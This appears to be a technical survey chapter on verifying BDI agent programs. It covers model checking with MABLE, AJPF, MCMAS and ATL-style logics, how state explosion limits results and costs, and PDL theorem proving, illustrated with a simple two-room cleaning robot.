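In AgentSpeak(F), an attitude can apply only to a simple fact, so one cannot write that r1 believes r2 intends to burn the garbage. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) describes MABLE, a C-like language that allows such combinations and also compiles to Promela.

A MABLE agent stores nested attitudes as sets within sets. Its beliefs include a set for what it thinks another agent believes, another for what it thinks that agent intends, and so on. To evaluate "agent 1 believes that a equals 10", agent 2 looks for a = 10 in its set for agent 1's beliefs. This representation is close to Fisher and Ghidini's contexts, and it avoids logical omniscience because the agent only looks facts up.

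The sets change when the program asserts or retracts a fact, or when a message arrives. The programmer specifies the effect of each type of message in a separate file. In one example, an agent that receives "inform p" comes to believe that the sender intends it to believe p, but does not come to believe p. The programmer can change this specification and run the check again to see how the same agents would behave if they trusted each other more.

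### Running the interpreter along every path

Each of these translations serves a single language. To check GOAL programs, a researcher would have to write another, representing GOAL's beliefs, goals and rules in a model checker's input language. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, considered this tedious and error-prone, so they moved the work of representing the language from the model checker to the interpreter.

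The system built by Dennis and colleagues has two parts. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a collection of Java classes for building interpreters. It supplies belief bases, plan libraries, intentions and common steps of a reasoning cycle, which a developer assembles to match a particular language. Agent JPF (AJPF) extends Java PathFinder to check any agent running on such an interpreter. The GOAL interpreter took about two weeks to build, and one for the SAAPL language took about one week. Dennis and colleagues also checked a system in which agents written in three different languages worked together.

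This approach is program model checking. Nobody writes down a state graph beforehand. AJPF runs the interpreter on the agent's program, and the graph emerges from the runs:

1. The interpreter performs one reasoning cycle of an agent.
2. AJPF compares the resulting state with those it has already visited. If the state is new, it continues from there.
3. Where the program or its environment has a choice, AJPF picks one option and remembers the others.
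4. When a run ends or returns to a known state, AJPF goes back to the most recent choice with an untried option and runs the program from that point.

For the cleaning agent, AJPF might first follow 0, 1a, 2a, 3a and 4. It would then return to 0 and follow 1b, 2b and 3b. The last plan of the second run ends by charging in room 2 with both rooms clean. The first run has already passed through this same situation, so AJPF can stop there.

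Model checking of this kind is therefore a form of execution. Both AJPF and the METATEM interpreter go back to earlier choices, but METATEM does so when a run fails and stops once it finds one that works, while AJPF does so when a run is acceptable and stops early only if it finds one that violates the property.

If an interpreter counts its reasoning cycles, the counter makes repeated states look new, so a robot that patrols two rooms forever seems to have infinitely many states. Developers can tell JPF to ignore such variables. They can also mark stretches of code as indivisible, so that JPF doesn't explore instruction orderings that don't affect the agents' behaviour.

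### Checking the property during the run

A run that violates an "eventually" property is infinite, but AJPF can execute only finitely many steps. Like other LTL model checkers, it uses a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite runs. The automaton accepts a run if, while reading it, the automaton enters accepting states infinitely often. AJPF builds a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property, and advances it as the program executes.

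The automaton for checking F (B clean1 ∧ B clean2) needs only one state, which is accepting. It stays there as long as the agent does not believe that both rooms are clean, and has no move once the agent does. Each of the cleaning agent's two runs reaches 3a or 3b, where the automaton has no move, so no run violates the property and it holds.

The property F G (B room1) holds if the agent eventually stays in room 1 for good. A run violates it if the agent is in room 2 infinitely often. The cleaning agent finishes in configuration 4, in room 2, and remains there. AJPF finds a violation when it detects that this state repeats and that the automaton passes through an accepting state each time. The counterexample is the path to configuration 4 followed by the loop, which together give a finite description of an infinite run.

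AJPF generally checks the property at the end of each reasoning cycle, not after every internal step of the interpreter. This saves work, but whoever defines the interpreter's reasoning cycle also decides at which moments the property is checked. If an interpreter for the cleaning agent completed a whole plan in each cycle, AJPF would not check the property when the agent is in room 2 with both rooms dirty.

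The result also depends on the AIL interpreter implementing the language faithfully. Dennis and colleagues implemented a variant of GOAL and did not prove it equivalent to the published definition, though they thought such a proof feasible. A GOAL programmer who uses a different interpreter needs some reason to believe that both interpreters would run the program the same way.

*Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, extends AJPF to separate exploration from checking. AJPF runs the program to generate a model, then exports the model to be checked in Spin or in PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities. This can make checking more efficient. It also lets users check properties that AJPF's own language cannot express, such as a bound on the probability of failure.

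### What the property language can express

AJPF's language combines five kinds of basic statement with the temporal operators "until" and "release", from which one can define "always" and "eventually":

| Statement | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Agent a believes f | f follows from a's beliefs, according to the language's own procedure for answering queries |
| Agent a has goal f | f is among a's goals |
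| Agent a intends f | f is among a's goals and a has selected a plan for it |
| Agent a has done f | The last action to change the environment was f, performed by a |
| f is perceptible | f is currently true in the environment |

The first row defines belief more broadly than AgentSpeak(F) does, because the agent's query procedure may use rules. If the cleaning agent believed that both rooms were clean and had a rule that the flat is clean when both rooms are, AJPF would count "the flat is clean" as a belief even though it was never stored. The checker uses the same query procedure as the agent, so it attributes only beliefs that the agent itself could find.

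Each basic statement concerns a simple fact, with no temporal operator or further attitude inside it. A temporal operator can apply to a belief, as in "Eventually the agent believes that room 1 is clean", but cannot appear inside one, as in "The agent believes that room 1 will eventually be clean".

This restriction rules out Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal, which the agent may drop when it believes that p will always be false. In AJPF's language, nothing corresponds to Bel G ¬p. A programmer could have the agent store a special belief, say hopeless1, when it concludes that it cannot clean room 1. The property would then be

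Goal clean1 U (B clean1 ∨ B hopeless1).

AJPF can check this, but it treats hopeless1 as an arbitrary name, so the formula is still true if the agent adds that belief after a single failed attempt. AJPF also lacks the "next" operator, so a formula cannot require the agent to charge in the reasoning cycle immediately after its battery goes flat.

### Putting an environment around the agent

JPF checks a closed Java program, but the agent's program does not determine what its sensors will report, so the user also has to supply an environment in Java. For a real robot, this environment has to be an abstraction of the physical world.

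One solution, proposed in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), is to check a property of the agent alone. G ¬bad, which says that nothing bad ever happens, is replaced with G B ¬bad, which says that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Similarly, F good becomes F B good. The agent has a finite set of choices to verify, while the effects of those choices in the world are typically infinite. As with the rover's faulty position sensor, the result does not show whether the agent's beliefs are correct.

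The environment then only has to supply every combination of inputs that could affect a decision. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe such a check on a "governor" agent, which chooses between tasks for a robot that tries to keep a person away from danger. The governor ranks the tasks by Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying orders second and the robot's own survival third. Dennis and Fisher use the laws as a test case and acknowledge the laws' shortcomings as ethics.

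In the complete robot, a simulator predicts the outcome of each task. For the check, Dennis and Fisher replaced the simulator with an environment that could return any of three results for each law and pair of tasks: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Three tasks form three pairs, so one law alone produces 3³ = 27 combinations. AJPF ran the governor on every combination. Whenever the governor chose a task that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or second.

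This result does not depend on how the simulator works, because the check covered every comparison it could return. However, a wrong prediction can still lead the governor to the wrong task.

### Models of knowledge

Other model checkers start from a description of a multi-agent system instead of a program. MCMAS is one of the best known. Its user lists each agent's possible local states and actions, which actions the agent may take in each local state, and how the state changes as a result. MCMAS builds an interpreted system from this description, so it can check statements about what agents know as well as temporal properties.

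Knowledge in this sense can include things that no agent has stored. Suppose a caretaker looks at the cleaning robot between plans and sees only which room it is in and whether its battery is charged. The caretaker knows the program and its starting point but does not remember earlier observations. The state graph then determines what the caretaker knows:

| What the caretaker sees | Possible configurations | What the caretaker knows |
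|---|---|---|
| Room 1, charged | 0 | Both rooms are dirty |
| Room 1, flat | 1a, 3b | Room 1 is clean |
| Room 2, flat | 1b, 3a | Room 2 is clean |
| Room 2, charged | 2a, 2b, 4 | At least one room is clean |

In the last row, the caretaker knows that one of the rooms is clean without knowing which. This knowledge depends on the whole set of reachable configurations, so a change elsewhere in the model can remove it. If the robot could also start in room 2 with a charged battery and two dirty rooms, the caretaker could not infer anything about either room from the last row.

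A handwritten description may not match the program, and a compiler that generates the description from the program can help. In *Automatic Verification of Teleo-reactive Programs Using a Model Checker*, Sato defined a mapping from the language TeleoR to interpreted systems and built a compiler that performs the translation for MCMAS. A TeleoR agent has a list of rules and keeps acting on the first one whose condition is true. A similar compiler for a BDI language would have to represent goals and plans as ordinary parts of the local state.

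### What an agent could achieve

So far, the properties have concerned what an agent will do. A designer may also want to know what it could do, for example whether two robots can keep a building clean however the people in it behave. Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), which MCMAS also supports, extends CTL with an operator for this. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ

means that the agents in the group A have a joint strategy that guarantees φ, whatever all the other agents do. A strategy tells an agent which action to take after each possible history of states.

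ATL considers every strategy that the available actions allow, and a BDI agent has only the plans that somebody wrote for it. The cleaning agent shows the difference. Its action specifications allow it to clean room 1 and then charge on the spot, so in ATL it has a strategy for reaching

clean1 ∧ room1 ∧ battery.

The agent's rules never take it there, because after cleaning room 1 it goes to room 2 to charge, and no rule brings it back with a charged battery once room 1 is clean.

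Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, built plan libraries into the logic to capture this difference. In their logic, BDI-ATLES, the operator has two subscripts:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ.

Here ω assigns some of the agents a set of capabilities, each standing for a collection of plans, and ϱ assigns the same agents their goals. These agents may use only strategies that result from following their plans to pursue their goals. Any agent without an entry in ω and ϱ can do anything physically possible.

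The example is a game with three locations in a row, A, B and C. The agent starts at the depot in B, its opponent starts at A, and the gold is at C. The agent wins if it and the gold are both at the depot. It may have up to three capabilities, which are Navigate, with plans for moving, Collect, with plans for picking up gold, and Deposit, with plans for dropping it. With only Collect and Deposit, the agent has no plan that takes it from B to C, although moving right is a legal action.

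A designer can test for such gaps by comparing two formulas. If ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ is true without restriction but false with the agents' actual plans and goals, the task is possible but the agents lack the plans or the motivation for it. The designer can add a capability to ω and check again before writing an agent that uses it. AJPF cannot test this directly because it runs only the plans in the program.

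BDI-ATLES achieves this by modelling agent programs much more simply. Each plan is a single action, as in the GOAL rules for the cleaning agent, so {moveR; suck} would have to be split into two plans, and the agent could change course between them. Strategies in ATL also depend on the actual history of the system, including facts that an agent may not have observed. An agent with unreliable or incomplete beliefs may therefore be unable to follow a strategy that exists in the model.

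## What does model checking cost, and what does a passed check show?

CTL model checking takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the model can be exponentially larger than the agent program it represents. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main reason model checking can take so long.

### Counting the cleaning agent's states

Suppose the cleaning agent looks after n rooms and can drive directly from any room to any other. Its location has n possible values and its battery has two. Each room has one of three statuses:

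- The agent has the goal of cleaning it.
- The agent believes it is clean.
- Neither of these is true.

A room cannot have both of the first two statuses, because the agent drops any goal it believes it has achieved. The agent's beliefs and goals therefore have at most 2n · 3ⁿ possible states.

| Rooms | Planning rules | Belief and goal states, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 36 |
| 5 | 6 | 2,430 |
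| 10 | 11 | 1,180,980 |
| 20 | 21 | about 139 billion |

Each extra room adds one rule to the program and more than triples the bound. A checker handling a million states per second would take over 38 hours for 20 rooms.

From its usual start, the two-room agent reaches only 11 of the 36 possible states. If it begins with the goal of cleaning every room, no room ever has the third status, so the factor 3ⁿ falls to 2ⁿ and ten rooms give at most 20,480 states. But the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of rooms, and a designer who wants to cover every possible set of starting goals needs all three statuses.

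The table also leaves out unfinished plans. Under the interleaved strategy, each of the 11 rules for ten rooms can have a plan in progress. Even if each plan had only three possible states (absent, just adopted or half finished), this would multiply the bound by up to 3¹¹, or 177,147. Adding agents also multiplies the number of states, so two robots with 1,000 states each can be in a million combinations.

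A compact description of the model saves space, but model checking is still hard in the worst case. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) proves that model checking is PSPACE-complete for several logics of knowledge when the input is a symbolic description of the model. La Torre and Parlato's result for BDI logics is similar.

### Measured running times

Bordini and colleagues timed both of their translations on the two garbage-clearing robots, checking that robot r1 will eventually intend to continue its search while believing that it is searching. With garbage placed at random on the grid, Spin took 66 seconds and Java PathFinder (JPF) took 18 hours 49 minutes, about 1,000 times as long. On a smaller problem, with the garbage at two fixed positions, Spin took 5 seconds and JPF took 77, about 15 times as long.

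Bordini and colleagues used preliminary models and an old version of JPF. Early experiments suggested that a version of JPF specialised for AgentSpeak would be at least ten times faster. AJPF, the later extension of JPF for agent programs, is still slow. It took between 10 seconds and 1 hour 19 minutes per property in one set of experiments on a satellite controller, reported in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*.

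The number of states does not fully determine these times. Checking one satellite agent took 18 minutes for 1,381 states, while checking another took 7 minutes for 2,890. According to Dennis and colleagues, this is because some agent programs need much more Prolog-style reasoning to work out each new state.

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) reports more recent measurements. Its example program controls three robots that carry workpieces across a warehouse, and is written in vGOAL, a language based on GOAL. A translator runs the vGOAL interpreter to generate every reachable state, then passes the resulting model to NuSMV, a CTL model checker, or to Storm, which handles probabilities.

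With one delivery per robot, all from the same pick-up station, the model had 1,799 states and the NuSMV route took a minute and a half. With three deliveries per robot, from a mixture of two stations, the model had 45,743 states and the NuSMV route took 7 hours 21 minutes. When each robot made all three of its deliveries from one station, the model had 22,652 states.

Between the smallest and largest cases, the number of states grew 25-fold and the time 288-fold. The linear bound does not predict this difference because it depends on transitions as well as states, excludes the work of generating the model, and does not apply to the symbolic algorithms NuSMV uses.

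Other kinds of model take much less time per state to check. *TraceFix* (2026) uses the TLA+ model checker TLC to check protocols that agents use to share locks and exchange messages. TLC finished checking each protocol in under a minute, including the largest, which had 7.7 million states.

| Tool and system | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin, garbage robots | 333,413 | 66 seconds | about 5,100 |
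| JPF, garbage robots | 236,946 | 18 h 49 min | 3.5 |
| AJPF, satellite agent | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min | 3.5 |
| vGOAL with NuSMV, warehouse robots | 45,743 | 7 h 21 min | 1.7 |
| TLC, largest *TraceFix* protocol | 7.7 million | under 60 seconds | over 128,000 |

These rates are not a ranking of the tools, because the computers, the programs and the meaning of a state differ. The top two rows are the closest comparison, since they cover the same robots and the same property. TLC's rate is for protocols alone, without an interpreter that processes an agent's beliefs and plans.

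The AJPF figures are a better guide to program model checking than the 18-hour result from 2006, which came from an early prototype. The vGOAL figures do not replace AJPF's, because the two tools have not run the same programs. Yang and Holvoet listed a comparison with AJPF as future work.

### Exporting the model

According to Yang and Holvoet, AJPF explores the whole state space again for every property. The two-stage method of Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) avoids this because AJPF exports its model once, and Spin or Prism can then check it repeatedly.

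How much time export saves depends on the number of properties to be checked. With twenty properties, AJPF generates the model once instead of twenty times. Export may save nothing if there is only one property, because AJPF still has to run the program along every path. It may even take longer, because an ordinary AJPF check can stop at the first violation and can abandon a path once the property can no longer fail on it, while an export has to include everything. The abstract of the 2013 paper stated that export improves efficiency, but a later version said only that it potentially does.

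According to Yang and Holvoet, Prism was significantly more efficient than AJPF or Spin in the two-stage experiments, but the largest model in those experiments had only 408 states. Their own largest model had 45,743 states, over 100 times as many. Generating the NuSMV input for that model took 6 hours 57 minutes and checking it took 24 minutes, so a faster checker could have reduced the total time by less than 6%.

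Later tools for BDI languages also separate state generation from checking. *CAN-Verify* (Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani, 2025) presents a tool that can find syntax errors in a BDI program, run it and model-check it. *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2025) describes a more efficient way of generating states, which is the slower stage, and reports significant improvements. Its case study is again a logistics system with up to three robots.

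### Making the model smaller

Another response to state explosion is to remove whatever the property does not depend on. Slicing removes these parts from the program before checking begins. Suppose the cleaning agent also had plans to announce its progress through a loudspeaker. If these plans never affected its cleaning or charging, a slicing tool could delete them before the model checker checks whether both rooms eventually become clean.

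*Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* reports that a slicing method from 2009 cut the running time for one property by 61%, making the check about 2.6 times faster. That saving is useful when a check takes hours, but it makes little difference to exponential growth, since each extra room more than triples the cleaning agent's bound.

Abstraction can save more by merging states that differ only in irrelevant details. To check whether all ten rooms eventually become clean, it may not matter which rooms are still dirty. The model could record the following instead:

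- how many rooms are dirty (0 to 10)
- whether the battery is charged
- whether the agent is in room 2, where it charges
- whether room 2 is dirty
- whether the agent's present room is dirty

This gives at most 11 · 2⁴ = 176 states instead of 20,480. But the designer has to justify treating the other rooms as interchangeable, and can't use the smaller model to check properties of a particular room, such as whether room 7 is always clean before room 8.

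The way a tool encodes a program can matter just as much. *BehaVerify* (2026) checks behaviour trees, a way of organising a robot's decisions as a tree of conditions and actions. Its experiment compared a naive encoding with an improved one on trees of increasing size, with a limit of five minutes per check:

| Nodes in the tree | Naive encoding, CTL | Improved encoding, CTL |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.62 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
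| 135 | 4.62 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 263 | 53.03 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 519 | over 5 minutes | 0.24 seconds |
| 2,055 | over 5 minutes | 2.24 seconds |

For the behaviour tree with 263 nodes, the naive encoding allowed about 2²²⁷ combinations of values, although only some 74,000 were reachable. The improved encoding reduced the reachable states to about 760. Behaviour trees have no explicit beliefs or goals, so a BDI language may not benefit as much. But the result suggests that a slow check may be due to the encoding as well as the agent.

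Symbolic methods represent many states at once. A common data structure is the binary decision diagram (BDD), which tests one yes-or-no variable at a time and shares parts that would otherwise repeat. A BDD for the set of all states in which the battery is charged needs only one test, however many rooms there are.

*ATL*AS* (2025) compared an explicit checker with a symbolic one on a strategic logic related to ATL. Both checked whether a group of agents could bring a counter to its maximum value. The explicit checker took over 27 hours on a model with nearly 500,000 states, while the symbolic checker took under an hour and a half on one with over three million.

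A counter's regular structure favours compact representation, but other systems may not compress as well. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments with BPpy, a tool for programs that coordinate through shared events. BDDs worked very well with few events, but the running time rose steeply as the number of events grew. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* proves that translating one compact way of describing accessibility relations into BDDs can make the description exponentially larger.

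Yang and Holvoet split their largest warehouse case into 11 smaller ones. Three each contained a single robot with all its deliveries, and eight contained all three robots with one delivery each, covering every combination of pick-up stations. The 11 checks took 25 minutes in total, compared with more than seven hours for the original case.

The split can find errors but cannot rule them out. Yang and Holvoet prove that if it finds an error, the original program is unsound, but they do not prove that it finds an error in every unsound program. For example, the first robot might start its second delivery with a low battery while another robot blocks its way to the charger. Neither set of checks would include this situation, because the single-robot checks leave out the other robot and the three-robot checks stop after one delivery each.

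### Checking decisions without modelling the world

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* proposes checking only what an agent decides given its beliefs, which also keeps the model small. To conclude anything about the world itself, the designer has to add assumptions and combine them with the result by logical deduction. Dennis and colleagues apply this method to a rescue robot, a group of satellites and a car.

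The rescue robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. Each time the robot checks its sensors, the environment reports either that it sees someone or that it doesn't. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

That result does not mean that the robot will find anyone. Dennis and colleagues therefore add three assumptions:

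- The robot believes that it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes that it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one square.

An automated theorem prover used these assumptions and the model-checking result to prove that the robot eventually finds the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving and never be in the same square as the robot.

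The same approach extends to two robots. A searching robot sends a message when it finds someone, and a lifting robot then clears the rubble. AJPF can check separately that the searcher sends the message and that the lifter responds to one. If messages always arrive, these two results imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe the person is free. Checking the robots separately avoids building a model of all their combined states.

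In one version of the program, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. AJPF cannot prove that the lifter ever believes the person is free, because the sensors might never report this. It can prove that the lifter will at least form the intention to free the person, unless it already believes the person is free.

### How state explosion limits the result

The satellites must take up positions in a formation. Each has three thrusters, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one bursts. A separate component turns continuous measurements such as fuel pressure into simple beliefs such as "thruster x is broken". Dennis and colleagues could read the agent's possible inputs from the code of this component.

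| Thrusters that could break | Assumptions | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Planning works, and plans take the satellite where they should | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| x, y and z | Planning works | It is holding its position or has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| x only | As in the first row, and switching fuel lines always repairs x | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min |

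The last row comes closest to what an operator would want to know, which is whether the satellite recovers from a failure, but it covers failures of only one thruster. Stating the same assumptions for the other two thrusters made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. State explosion therefore limited what Dennis and colleagues could establish, as well as slowing the checks.

Another simplification limits the number of states by letting new sensor reports and messages arrive only when the agent acts, as if its reasoning took no time. A passed check therefore does not cover a thruster that breaks while the agent is deciding what to do. The checks also exclude corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents.

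A model of the environment can be wrong in two ways. If it allows things that cannot happen, a property that holds on every run of the model still holds for the real system, although the checker may report failures that could never occur. If it leaves out something that can happen, a property that passes the check may not hold for the real system. Random inputs tend to cause the first kind of error, which is safer but produces more states. Removing some of those inputs to save time risks the second kind.

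A model can pass a check because it omits a failure, as the garbage robot example shows. In the model of Bordini and colleagues, r1's gripper never fails more than twice on the same piece of garbage. One property that passed is that r1 eventually drops a piece of garbage after intending to take it to r2. This would be false if the gripper jammed permanently on the first piece, because r1 is programmed to keep trying for as long as it perceives garbage at its location, and so would stay in the same square forever.

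A passed check also holds only for the size of the example checked. A pass on a five-by-five grid with at most two pieces of garbage does not cover a larger grid or a third piece. Some checkers also limit the length of the run. BPpy has a mode that looks for violations only within a fixed number of steps, so a pass in this mode does not rule out later violations.

The assumptions written into a property also limit what a passed check shows. The first row of the table applies only if every plan takes the satellite to its destination, which Dennis and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee. They would prefer probabilistic results, such as that if sensors and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, the agent avoids believing that it is in a bad state 97% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative. The vGOAL translator makes this kind of analysis possible by letting the programmer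 give each action a probability of success.

A property that sounds reassuring may be weak. One of the two properties in Yang and Holvoet's timing experiments requires only that there be an error-free run in which the robots complete their deliveries. A program could satisfy it and still have other runs in which the robots never finish. Their safety property, by contrast, covers every run.

### The physical system below the agent

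The car in the third case study has adaptive cruise control. Loos and colleagues had earlier used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine computation with physical motion, to prove that cars following certain rules do not collide. In their proof, the safe distance depends on the cars' speeds, braking power and reaction times.

Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that follows the same rules but also tries to drive at the speed limit and overtake slower cars. AJPF proved that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The physical proof covers the distance calculation. The agent check shows that the extra goals do not make the agent break the rule, but a faulty distance sensor could still cause a crash.

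Other tools model physical motion. *Verse* (2026) checks groups of cars and drones by calculating regions that contain every position they could reach. One scenario with seven agents had only 37 discrete states but took 90 seconds to check, because each state also requires calculating how the agents move.

The outcome can depend on how precise that calculation is. In a scenario with three cars, *Verse* explored 7 states with one calculation method and 49 with another that produced looser regions. Sensor accuracy matters too. In an unsafe scenario, *Verse* found a failure after four states with an exact sensor, but in the first state with one that could be wrong by half a metre. The second run was shorter only because it failed sooner, so running times are hard to interpret without the verdict.

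### Automation and counterexamples

Despite these limits, model checking finds errors that other methods miss. Dennis and colleagues had already tested the satellite program in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent introduced hardware failures, and on physical test equipment. AJPF then found cases that the program did not handle. In one, the agent had already abandoned a manoeuvre when a report arrived that another thruster had broken. In another, the agent had repaired a thruster, which then reported a new fault. The programmers added plans for these cases.

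Some errors depend on an unusual order of events, which testers may never think to try. A model checker tries every order that the environment model allows, and the user does not have to come up with a proof. When a property fails, the counterexample shows the programmer where to look for the error. *TraceFix* also uses counterexamples to repair the protocols it checks.

Model checking runs before deployment, so it does not slow the agent down. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives this as a reason for using AJPF. An overnight check may be acceptable for a robot that engineers update a few times a year, but less so for a program they change every hour.

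The check runs automatically, but the user has to set it up. Dennis and colleagues chose the sensor inputs by hand and hoped to automate this step so that nobody would overlook an input. The user also has to choose the properties, state the assumptions and decide which parts of the environment to leave out when the model becomes too large.

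## How are an agent's properties proved?

A theorem prover derives the property from axioms about what each of the cleaning agent's actions does, without exploring the agent's state graph. A program can find the derivation automatically for some logics, but for richer ones a person plans the proof in a proof assistant, which checks every step.

Alechina and colleagues used automated theorem proving for SimpleAPL, partly because they knew of no model checker for propositional dynamic logic (PDL), while theorem provers for it already existed.

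### The agent as a PDL program

PDL builds programs from actions with four operations:

- a; b: do a, then b.
- a ∪ b: do either a or b.
- P?: continue if P is true. If P is false, this path has no execution.
- a*: repeat a any finite number of times, possibly zero.

"If P then a else b" becomes (P?; a) ∪ (¬P?; b). One of the two tests always fails, so only one branch can run. Each planning rule of the cleaning agent becomes a test on its goals and beliefs, followed by its plan. One round of the program is a choice among the three rules:

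```
vac =   (Goal clean1 ∧ B battery)?; ((B room1?; suck) ∪ (¬B room1?; moveL; suck))
      ∪ (Goal clean2 ∧ B battery)?; ((B room2?; suck) ∪ (¬B room2?; moveR; suck))
      ∪ (¬B battery)?; ((B room2?; charge) ∪ (¬B room2?; moveR; charge))
```

Alechina and colleagues proved that this kind of translation is faithful for any SimpleAPL agent that finishes each plan before adopting another. Such an agent can reach a configuration with no plan in progress exactly when some number of rounds leads to a state with the same beliefs and goals.

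The interleaved strategy is harder to express, because a plan that cannot run alone may be able to run when interleaved with another. For example, {suck; suck} cannot run by itself because the first suction drains the battery, but a second plan may charge the battery in between. Alechina and colleagues therefore add an operator that interleaves the steps of two programs. Every formula with this operator has an equivalent in ordinary PDL, but the equivalent may be doubly exponential in length. Existing PDL provers did not support the operator, so the machine proofs cover only the non-interleaved strategy.

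### Axioms for the actions

Besides [π]A, which is about every execution of π, PDL has ⟨π⟩A, which means that some execution of π ends in a state where A is true. With ⊤ for a formula that is always true, ⟨suck⟩⊤ means that the agent is able to suck. Alechina and colleagues add five kinds of axiom to those of classical logic and PDL:

| Axiom | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | No agent has as a goal what it already believes | B clean1 → ¬Goal clean1 |
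| A2 | An agent that wants p to be false believes p | Goal ¬clean1 → B clean1 |
| A3 | An action has its specified effects and changes nothing else | See below |
| A4 | An action is impossible if none of its preconditions is true | ¬B room1 → ¬⟨moveR⟩⊤ |
| A5 | An action is possible if one of its preconditions is true | B room1 ∧ B battery → ⟨suck⟩⊤ |

One instance of A3 describes the first suction in room 1:

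Goal clean1 ∧ Goal clean2 ∧ B room1 ∧ B battery → [suck](B clean1 ∧ Goal clean2 ∧ B room1 ∧ ¬B battery).

The action changes the agent's beliefs about room 1 and the battery. The axiom also has to state that the agent is still in room 1 and still wants room 2 clean, because a prover can't derive that these facts stay the same without an axiom. A frame axiom is one that states what an action leaves unchanged.

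Alechina and colleagues proved the system sound and complete, meaning that a formula can be derived in it if and only if the formula is true in all models of the action specifications.

### Three rounds leave both rooms clean

The formula to prove is the one about vac³:

Goal clean1 ∧ Goal clean2 ∧ B battery ∧ B room1 → [vac³](B clean1 ∧ B clean2).

Three laws of PDL break the program into single actions:

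```
[a; b]A    ↔  [a][b]A
[a ∪ b]A   ↔  [a]A ∧ [b]A
[P?]A      ↔  (P → A)
```

The proof has to cover every rule because of the law for choice. A rule whose test fails needs no further work, because the law for tests makes the test the left side of an implication, and an implication with a false left side is true.

In round one the battery is charged, so the test of the charging rule fails and both cleaning rules apply. For the room 1 rule, the agent is already in room 1, so its plan is just suck, and the instance of A3 above gives the result. For the room 2 rule, the domain axiom that the agent is never in both rooms implies that it is not in room 2. Its plan is therefore moveR; suck, and two more instances of A3 give the result.

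In round two the battery is flat whichever rule the agent chose, so only the charging rule applies. In round three the battery is charged again. An agent that has cleaned room 1 believes clean1, so by A1 it no longer has clean1 as a goal, and only the rule for room 2 applies. The reasoning is similar for an agent that has cleaned room 2, except that it has to move left first. Either way, the agent ends the round believing both rooms are clean.

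The proof uses nine instances of A3, one for each action in the two runs. It covers the same configurations as the model checker did, so it saves no work for this property. However, it does show which assumptions matter. For example, the starting room doesn't matter, because the same conclusion follows without B room1 if we add a second domain axiom stating that the agent is always in one of the rooms.

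A formula of the form [π]A is also true when π has no complete execution. After four rounds the cleaning agent has nothing left to do, so a fifth round is impossible. One can therefore prove that after any five rounds both rooms are dirty. To rule out an empty result of this kind, Alechina and colleagues also prove

Goal clean1 ∧ Goal clean2 ∧ B battery ∧ B room1 → ⟨vac³⟩(B clean1 ∧ B clean2),

which means that the agent can complete three rounds and end with both rooms clean.

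Both formulas can be true even though the agent may leave room 1 dirty. Suppose that a faulty door makes moveL impossible. If the agent cleans room 1 first, it never needs to move left, and that run makes the ⟨vac³⟩ formula true. If it cleans room 2 first, it gets stuck in the third round with room 1 still dirty. The [vac³] formula covers only runs that complete three rounds, so this run does not make it false. A designer can detect the fault by also trying to prove [vac²]⟨vac⟩⊤, which requires that a third round is possible after any two rounds.

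### Any number of rounds

Alechina and colleagues also prove a property called blind commitment:

Goal clean1 → [vac⁺](B clean1 ∨ Goal clean1).

Here vac⁺ stands for one or more rounds. However long the agent runs, it either still has the goal or believes that it has achieved it. A proof that followed the rounds one at a time would never end, so this proof uses induction. The main step is to show that a single round preserves the property:

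B clean1 ∨ Goal clean1 → [vac](B clean1 ∨ Goal clean1).

The team proved this lemma with MSPASS, the prover it used for formulas without repetition. It then completed the proof with PDL-TABLEAU, which can handle repetition.

Blind commitment does not require the agent to make progress. A robot that only charged its battery and drove around would satisfy it, as long as it never dropped the goal.

### How many axioms the prover needs

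MSPASS, run through a web page, proved the ⟨vac³⟩ formula almost instantly. But the researchers had written its input by hand and included only four instances of A3 and four of A5. These instances describe the single run that begins with room 1. That is enough to show that a successful run exists, but choosing them requires already knowing how the run goes.

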